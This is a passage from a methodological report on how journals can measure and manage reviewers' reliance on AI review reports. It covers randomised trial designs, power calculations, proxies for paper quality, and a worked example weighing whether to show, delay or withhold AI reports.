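A journal with a core of frequent reviewers could also borrow the design of the experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Each clinician received AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, and that case showed how they decided without it.

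### Giving reviewers different AI reports

A journal can also measure w without a blind group. It generates two AI reports on each paper, preferably with different models, and randomly assigns one to each of two reviewers. If the AI scores differ by 2 points and the reviewer with the more favourable report scores the paper 0.6 points higher on average, w is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The paper's true quality cancels out because both reviewers judge the same paper.

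The estimate is more precise when the two AIs often disagree. If each AI is as noisy as a reviewer and the true weight is 0.4, the margin of error in a 300-paper trial would be about 0.09 with the error correlation Kohli found between AIs (0.39) and 0.14 with the one Spiro found (0.77). Two runs of the same model would probably be more alike, making the estimate less precise.

This method measures only how reviewers respond to points on which the AIs differ. They might follow a report more closely when it raises an objection that any competent model would raise. The journal should use only genuine reports, because invented criticisms of a live submission could harm its authors. The grant experiment used invented scores, but those could not affect the awards.

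### How many papers a trial needs

Measuring agreement between reviewers takes many more papers than measuring w. Baumann and colleagues found a score correlation of 0.18 between human reviewers at ICLR. Suppose a journal starts from the same figure and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.28, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard test, which *Testing the Magnitude of Correlations Across Experimental Conditions* sets out, first converts each correlation *r* into

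z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

This gives 0.182 and 0.288, a difference of 0.106. With *n* papers in each group and two reviewers per paper, the standard error of the difference is √[2/(n − 3)]. For 80% power, the difference must be 2.8 standard errors, so

n = 3 + 2 × (2.8 / 0.106)² ≈ 1,400

The trial therefore needs about 2,800 papers in total. With three reviewers per paper, there are three pairs to compare, so about 650 papers per group would be enough.

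The next table shows how much reliance would produce a given rise in correlation. It assumes that the original correlation of 0.18 comes entirely from true quality and that all errors are independent. The break-even weights are for panels of three.

| Reliance weight | AI's error variance, relative to one reviewer's | Correlation between exposed reviewers | Papers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
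| 0.19 | 1 | 0.28 | 1,400 |
| 0.29 (break-even) | 2 | 0.43 | 210 |
| 0.37 | 1 | 0.47 | 150 |
| 0.50 (break-even) | 1 | 0.65 | 50 |

The rise to 0.28 corresponds to a weight of 0.19, which would make this panel more accurate. Reliance heavy enough to make the panel less accurate should produce a much larger rise. A journal that sends 300 papers a year to reviewers, with half in each group, has only about a 15% chance of detecting the rise to 0.28. It would probably notice if reviewers gave the break-even weight to an AI as noisy as themselves, but might miss it if the AI were noisier.

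A non-significant result from a trial of that size would not be evidence of independence. *cocor*, an article on software for comparing correlations, gives an example with fictional data from groups of 291 and 334. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.20, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.26).

Several journals could run the same trial together. Ten journals with 280 papers each would reach the required 2,800. Each should first compare its own blind and exposed reviewers, and the group should then average the differences. If the journals merged their scores instead, differences between lenient and strict journals would look like agreement between reviewers. For example, merging scores from two equally large journals whose averages are two points apart could raise the correlation from 0.18 to 0.45, if scores within each journal have a variance of 2. The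 pooled result would be an average, so it might not apply to a journal whose reviewers rely on AI unusually heavily.

A very large venue could run the trial alone. Jessica Hullman reports in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that the machine-learning journal TMLR now receives 500 submissions every 19 days. At that rate, it could supply enough submissions for the trial in about three and a half months.

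### Why agreement does not reveal accuracy

Suppose the trial finds that the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.28. Reviewers may agree more because the AI report helped them see what was in the paper, or because they copied the report's mistakes. In the next table, the variance of true quality is 0.18 in every row, and each panel has three reviewers.

| Reviewers | Private error variance | Shared error variance | Score correlation | Panel's error variance |
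|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Exposed, report reduces private errors | 0.46 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Exposed, report adds a shared error | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The last two panels agree equally well, but one is much more accurate than the blind panel and the other is less accurate. Scores are less spread out in the second row than in the third, but that doesn't reliably tell the panels apart, because scores can also bunch together when reviewers use less of the scale.

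*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* proposes comparing how much reviewers disagree. The comparison would therefore show how much agreement the report creates, but a journal would still have to assume something about accuracy to decide whether that agreement was desirable. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge agreed with the recommendations more often after seeing them, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

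### Stand-ins for true quality

To estimate V, A and q, a journal has to compare scores with a measure from outside the original reviews. These measures differ in how soon the journal can get them, which papers they cover and whether they share the reviewers' errors.

| Stand-in | When available | Covers rejected papers? | Repeats reviewers' errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Immediately | Yes | No, because the flaw is known |
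| Expert re-review | Within months | Yes | Probably, where experts share reviewers' tastes |
| Replication | After years | Rarely | Sometimes, if it repeats a faulty design |
| Later corrections | After years | Only if published elsewhere | Yes, for errors that nobody looks for |
| Citations | After years | Only if published elsewhere | Yes, for fame and fashion |

Planted flaws give the cleanest measure of whether an AI and a reviewer miss the same things, but the answer depends on which flaws the journal plants. Zubeldia and colleagues found that detection usually rose with severity, though the better systems still caught 57% to 73% of the subtle mistakes. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. As a remedy, Litvak considers giving more weight to kinds of error that AI systems seldom catch, on the assumption that many more of them go unnoticed,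 but this fails for errors that no system catches. Flaws can also be too hard for people to find. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, which is far too few to show whether humans and AI miss the same flaws.

Expert re-review covers a paper's importance as well as its correctness, but it takes a lot of time. The scientists recruited by Kim, Yoon and colleagues spent nearly six hours per paper just judging other people's criticisms. Using an AI judge instead would reintroduce the correlated errors the journal is trying to measure. When the same team had an AI judge several criticisms of a paper in one conversation, its early judgments influenced later ones. On one paper, it rated all the complaints about missing replication as significant, with nearly identical reasoning, while the experts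 consistently rated them as marginal.

Hullman argues that replication, though it seems more objective, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be true. A real effect can fail to replicate if the study was too small, and a false one can replicate reliably if every study uses the same faulty measurement. Hullman recommends naming the specific quality that a stand-in such as replication is meant to reveal. In an example based on psychology studies, knowing whether a result had replicated helped to judge its signal-to-noise ratio, but not whether the effect was in the reported direction.

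Corrections and retractions are rare, and they depend on how closely anyone reads a paper after publication. Citations are plentiful, but papers by famous authors or on popular topics get more of them, so citation counts would hide the errors of reviewers who favor the same papers. Acceptance by a prominent journal can also bring a paper more citations, which makes the decision to accept it look right.

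All three slower measures are hard to apply to rejected papers, because the journal often never learns how good those papers were. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation partly solves this. Suppose a journal randomly assigns 300 papers to each group and accepts 75 from each. Serious flaws later emerge in 12 of the papers accepted by blind reviewers and 8 of those accepted by exposed reviewers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of flawed papers, so the exposed reviewers must have rejected about four more of them. Since both groups accepted 75 papers, the exposed reviewers must also have rejected about four fewer sound ones. Showing the report therefore prevented about eight wrong decisions, although the total number in each group remains unknown. The comparison is fair only if the people who look for flaws after publication don't know which papers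 had exposed reviewers. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### One journal from start to finish

All the figures in this example are invented. A journal sends 600 papers a year to three reviewers each, who score them from 1 to 10. It also has an AI report on each paper, which it could show to reviewers at once, show only after they have submitted a first score, or withhold. The editor averages the human scores and does not count the AI's.

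**Estimating w.** The journal shows reviewers the AI report immediately on 300 randomly chosen papers and delays it on the other 300. The delayed papers also supply the blind group, because their first scores come from reviewers who haven't seen the AI report. The Alignment journal, a new journal for AI alignment research, plans to release AI reports after the first human review to avoid anchoring.

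For each extra point in the AI's hidden score, reviewers' first scores are 0.32 points higher and their revised scores are 0.46 points higher. The scores of reviewers who saw the report immediately are 0.59 points higher. By the formula above, w is about 0.2 when the journal delays the report and about 0.4 (with a margin of error of about 0.09) when reviewers see it immediately.

**Estimating V, A and q.** Three new experts re-review 100 of the papers in the delayed group, without seeing the AI report or the earlier reviews. The journal uses their average score as a stand-in for true quality. It corrects for differences in average strictness and then calculates how far the first scores and the AI's scores differ from the experts' average.

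The experts also make mistakes, which affect every comparison. The journal uses their disagreements with one another to estimate that their average has an error variance of 0.4, and it subtracts this variance from each figure.

| Quantity | Measured against the experts | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of one reviewer (V) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Error variance of the panel's average (B) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
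| Error variance of the AI (A) | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Covariance of the AI's and the panel's errors (C) | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Error correlation between the AI and one reviewer (q) | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The error correlation would have appeared more than twice as high without the correction, because when the experts overrate a paper, the AI and the reviewers both seem to have underrated it.

**Computing the break-even point.** The formula for reviewers who all read the same report gives a break-even weight of

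2 × (0.8 − 0.22) / (2.4 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.22) = 0.42

and the best weight is half of that, 0.21. Reviewers who see the report immediately are just below the break-even weight, and those who see it later are almost exactly at the best one. The journal should therefore delay the report.

With only 100 re-reviewed papers, the 95% range is about 1.6 to 3.2 for A and −0.08 to 0.28 for q. The next table gives the panel's error variance under each policy, keeping the other estimates fixed.

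| Assumption | Break-even weight | Withhold | Delay (w = 0.2) | Show at once (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates: A = 2.4, q = 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.78 |
| Better AI: A = 1.6, q = 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.58 | **0.54** |
| Worse AI: A = 3.2, q = 0.28 | 0.07 | **0.80** | 0.87 | 1.14 |

Each policy is best in one row. Measuring w more precisely would not settle which policy is best overall, because the rows differ on this as a result of A and q. To halve the margins of error for A and q, the journal would need to have 400 papers re-reviewed instead of 100. That would take 1,200 expert reviews, two-thirds as many as it obtains for all its submissions in a year.

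Delaying the report is still a sensible choice. If the AI is better than expected, the journal loses only 0.04 compared with showing the report at once. If the AI is worse, the journal loses 0.07 by delaying compared with withholding the report, but would lose 0.34 by showing it at once. Delaying also preserves the first scores, so the editor can return to them if later evidence shows that the AI is misleading reviewers.

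More re-reviews would not remove a bias that the experts share with the reviewers. Suppose this bias contributes 0.2 to the human panel's error variance of 0.8, and the AI does not have it. Measured against the experts' re-reviews, the panel would look more accurate than it is, with an error variance of 0.6, and the AI would look less accurate, with 2.6 instead of 2.4. The covariance would still be 0.22, so the journal would calculate a break-even weight of 0.28 when the true figure was 0.42. If reviewers gave the AI report a weight of 0.4, the journal would withhold it even though it reduced the effect of their bias and made the panel slightly more accurate.
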